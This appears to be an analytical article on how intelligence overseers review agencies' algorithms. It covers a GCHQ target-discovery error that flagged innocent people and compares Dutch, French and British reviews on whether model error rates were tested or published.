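In October 2026 IPCO published its report for 2025. According to Martin, the report describes a failure in GCHQ's "target discovery", its search for previously unknown people of interest. The method was unreliable for users of one internet application, which IPCO did not name. In "a small number of cases", GCHQ linked innocent people's phone numbers or online accounts to terrorism-related crime.

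Five of these mistakes led to stops at ports or airports under counter-terrorism powers. Officers detained people, copied the contents of their devices and took biometrics such as fingerprints.

IPCO did not explain how the application misled GCHQ. Martin suggests that it may have routed users' traffic through other people's devices. If a suspect's messages pass through a stranger's phone, the connection records can make the stranger appear to be in touch with the suspect's contacts. A method that looks for such contacts will then wrongly flag the stranger, and following the records more carefully will make the error look more certain.

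It is not public whether the method used machine learning. An analyst working from a fixed rule or a model trained on contact records could make the same mistake. The lesson for a reviewer is similar in both cases because the mistake was about what the data meant, and inspecting a model's weights would probably not have revealed it.

IPCO thought that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and that it acted to limit the harm as soon as it knew. It added that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". That is fair for this particular application, but internet services change constantly, and an agency can foresee that some of them will eventually violate its assumptions about who is talking to whom. If GCHQ had regularly checked a random sample of its leads against independent evidence, it might have noticed that users of this application kept turning out to be innocent. GCHQ's spokesperson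 declined to comment.

The method's overall accuracy is hard to judge from the number of stops alone. Five wrong leads would be a 10% error rate if the method had produced 50 leads that ended in a stop, but 0.1% if it had produced 5,000. Without that total, the case is strong evidence that false positives in target discovery can harm people, but weak evidence of how often they do.

### What the overseers examined

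The table compares the Dutch reviews with the French parliamentary committee's examination of the country's algorithms and with IPCO's discussions of AI during inspections in 2024. "No" means the overseer left something out of the review or did not publish it. "Not stated" means the overseer may have done it without saying so publicly.

| Review | Documents or logs read | Outputs sampled | System seen running | Model tested | Error rate published |
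|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch checks of intercepted metadata, 2018 and 2019 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | No, the checks concerned permission | No |
| Dutch check of general analysis, 2020 (unfinished) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Dutch review of open-source tools, 2021 | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Dutch review of bulk datasets, 2026 | Yes | A sample of datasets, not of a model's results | Inspectors worked in the services' systems | Not stated | No |
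| French algorithms, 2026 | Settings of some algorithms | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| British discussions of AI, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |

None of these reviews gives a measured error rate for a named model. The publicly available error figures come from leaked slides about SKYNET, anonymous officers' accounts of Lavender, and a court case about airline passengers. Only the figure from the court case is official and backed by a government, and it concerns matches against passenger records, not an intelligence agency's model.

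### Untested or just unpublished?

The columns may be empty because overseers are still finding out where agencies use AI. The Dutch record fits this explanation well. In 2019 CTIVD described technical inspection as a new form of oversight that would cover the workings of algorithms and models, among other subjects. Its specialists were then still mapping the services' computer systems. IPCO's Scope of Interest has a similar purpose.

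An agency may not know what systems it has either. New Zealand's inspector-general reported in 2024 that the GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, had hosted a foreign partner's signals intelligence system for several years without telling its minister, and that the agency's later leaders had lost track of it. The inquiry concerned control of a collection system, not the accuracy of a model. But if senior officials can lose track of a system their agency hosts, an overseer's first inventory of its software is likely to have gaps.

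The other explanation is that overseers have done more than they can publish. Privacy International studied British agencies for a report published in November 2026, and could conclude only that they are "likely" using AI for tasks such as translation, summarising and profiling. The group says this use is almost entirely secret. If an overseer had tested a GCHQ model and found it poor, it would have good reason not to publish the details, because a target could use them to avoid detection.

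The Dutch review of open-source tools is unusual because it describes its secret annex. CTIVD wrote that the annex gave more detail about the services' methods but reported no unlawful conduct that the public version left out. The 2026 review had no secret annex. Readers of these two reports can therefore be fairly confident that they have seen the main legal findings.

Conclusions about accuracy are less certain. A tool can be lawful even if it is wrong half the time, so CTIVD could have put an error rate in the 2021 annex without contradicting its statement. This seems unlikely, because it is hard to see how CTIVD could have obtained a reliable figure. The inspectors did not examine individual uses of the tools, staff had not recorded every failed search, and the services had not adequately checked the reliability of the data.

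The first explanation is much stronger for the Dutch reviews up to 2021, because CTIVD could not have secretly measured the errors of applications whose logs did not show what staff had done with them. IPCO's public descriptions of its work on AI are too brief to settle the question for Britain.

Overseers could clear up much of this uncertainty without revealing secrets. They could publish the number of models they tested each year and the number for which they obtained an error rate they trusted, without naming the models. IPCO did something similar in the GCHQ case, where it disclosed the number of stops but not the application that caused them.
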